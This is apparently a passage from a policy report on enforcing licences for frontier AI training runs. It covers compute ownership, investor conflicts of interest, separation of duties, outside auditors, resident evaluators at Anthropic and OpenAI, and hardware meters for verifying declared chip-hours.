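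The case for a narrower rule is that very few companies own such clusters. The rental rule leaves out three of the five developers, but any regulator could name them, and the Colossus, Prometheus and Hyperion clusters are public knowledge. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can supply compute for frontier AI than can run a bank. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, contrasts the large, identifiable customers that book long training jobs with the huge number of small, often automated requests that arrive during inference.

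Few other developers could use the uncovered machines either. If Meta let another company train on Hyperion, that would normally be a rental, and the rental rule would apply. To avoid that rule, the other company would have to become part of Meta, much as Cursor's use of Colossus became internal when SpaceX bought Cursor.

A government could keep the rental rule for cloud companies and put a direct duty on the few developers that own large amounts of compute. This is a good way to find the owners, at least for American companies, but it works less well for smuggled chips in China or classified government machines.

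Finding out who owns the chips doesn't reveal the owners' training runs. A regulator could realistically send inspectors to three companies, but the inspectors would still need reliable records of which jobs used which chips.

### When the checker has a stake in the model

Heim and colleagues warn that a compute provider and a developer in the same company, or in a close partnership, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress.

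A parent company may still have reason to take the duty seriously. A heavy fine would hurt all of Google, including businesses that gain little from a new Gemini model. But the threat of a fine will deter the company only if the government has a good chance of discovering an unlicensed run.

Investment creates a similar conflict of interest between separate companies. By late October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times. On certain conditions, Amazon had promised up to $15 billion more and Google up to $20 billion more. Amazon's economic stake was about 9% and Google's at least 6.6%. If either company stopped an Anthropic training run, it could lose rental income and reduce the value of its stake.

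The contracts could make a refusal even more expensive, because Anthropic can leave its $110 billion Amazon contract if Amazon fails to deliver. A licensing law would need to specify that refusing an unlicensed run doesn't count as a failure to deliver. Otherwise, Anthropic might be able to leave the contract because Amazon obeyed the law.

Google also has a reason to refuse Anthropic too readily, because Claude competes with Gemini. Anthropic says in its prospectus that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", so a mistaken or self-interested refusal could do serious damage. Heim and colleagues' proposal includes an appeals process, which a developer renting from a competitor would particularly need.

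The 48% would shrink if the law did not accept shareholders as separate checkers. Amazon and Google, which both own shares in Anthropic, supplied most of its compute in 2025, and excluding all of Anthropic's compute would lower the share to 28%. The share could fall further because Heim and colleagues also list OpenAI and Microsoft as close financial partners. OpenAI hasn't published how much of its compute came from each supplier.

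According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), outsiders who assess its models should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Amazon and Google hold equity in Anthropic, so they would fail this test if a law made them check Anthropic's licences.

### Separating duties inside a company

One remedy is to separate the staff who approve a training run from the staff who want it. At Google, for example, the unit that assigns chips could refuse to release a large block without a valid licence number. DeepMind's managers would not be able to override the refusal or set the pay of the people who made it.

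The two sides overlap at Meta. Daniel Gross is one of three leaders of Meta Compute, the company's internal initiative for AI infrastructure, and also a leader in Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*. This overlap may help Meta use its chips efficiently, but under a licensing regime those jobs would ideally be further apart.

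Heim and colleagues suggest backing up separation with penalties and outside pressure. A government could license compute providers, and a provider that failed in its duties could lose its licence or its access to the newest chips. Spot checks and protection for whistleblowers would make false reporting riskier. Heim and colleagues also suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

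There doesn't appear to be any published test of separated duties for training licences. Separation would probably prevent careless violations, such as a research team starting a large run without telling the legal department. It would do much less to stop a violation ordered by the chief executive, who is in charge of both units.

### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could examine a company's compute records without working for either unit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety and security audits of the leading developers. The auditors would have access to confidential information, including how a company allocates its compute, which is what a licence check requires.

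Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance and say the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception. An audit in 2026 could therefore find errors in a company's declared runs, but it could not rule out undeclared ones.

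Outside review has already found weaknesses in a developer's own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, and criticises the sample size and questions of a survey on which Anthropic relied. This is only indirect evidence that compute audits would work, because METR judged an argument, whereas a licence auditor would mostly compare chip-hours.

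In September 2026 all five developers and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, concerns safety practices in general, and doesn't require anyone to account for training compute.

Payment can undermine an auditor's independence as easily as shares can. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for evaluation work, and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluation work, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give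 it access and free use of their models.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between industry and audit jobs. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the company under review. One way would be a levy on all large developers, which the regulator would pay out to auditors.

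### Resident inspectors

Inspectors who work inside a company can follow a training run as it happens. The closest existing example is at Anthropic, which announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared this to the way bank regulators permanently station inspectors in the largest banks.

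METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Those limits need not prevent a licence check, because an inspector can add up chip-hours without knowing how the model works. Anthropic gives compute information as an example of material that is too commercially sensitive to publish but can be shared with an evaluator that has deeper access.

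Anthropic and OpenAI were slower to accept such terms than their public promises suggested. On 5 October, both still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

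OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. The team can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

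Unlike bank inspectors, METR and Apollo were chosen by the companies, and no law obliges the companies to keep them. They also have no power to stop a training run. A licensing law could give that power to government inspectors, or to private ones the regulator appoints.

The best-documented arrangements are at the two developers that rent most of their compute, where cloud companies could already provide a second set of records. Inspectors would add more at Google, Meta and SpaceX, where no outside operator sees the in-house training runs. Six inspectors might be enough for each company if they followed only its largest runs, since Google or Meta would rarely have more than a few of those at once.

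### Meters

Inspectors would need measurements to compare with the company's account. Billing records only estimate compute use, but Heim and colleagues describe how to measure it more directly from the hardware. Counters in each chip record how many instructions it has carried out. Network equipment records the data passing between servers, which helps show whether they are working on the same job.

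The company controls these counters on its in-house compute and could interfere with them. *SoK* (2025) found a similar weakness in confidential virtual machines, which are rented public-cloud servers whose contents even the cloud company is not supposed to be able to read. The cloud companies keep significant control over attestation, the process by which hardware proves what software it is running. If Google controls that process on its own machines, the reliability of a signed reading from them still depends partly on Google. The study concerns customers' privacy, so meters for training runs would need separate tests.

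A regulator could put its own power meter where electricity enters the site, but the reading would be too crude to reveal a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Completing that run in 90 days would take 38,000 H100e, which would draw about 32 megawatts if supplied by GB200s. That is roughly 3% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the site's total consumption might hardly change if SpaceXAI switched those chips from running chatbots to training. Sealed meters on the power supply and network links of each large block of chips would be more informative. Inspectors could compare the readings with the company's job logs and ask about any block that ran at a steady load for weeks without a declared training run.
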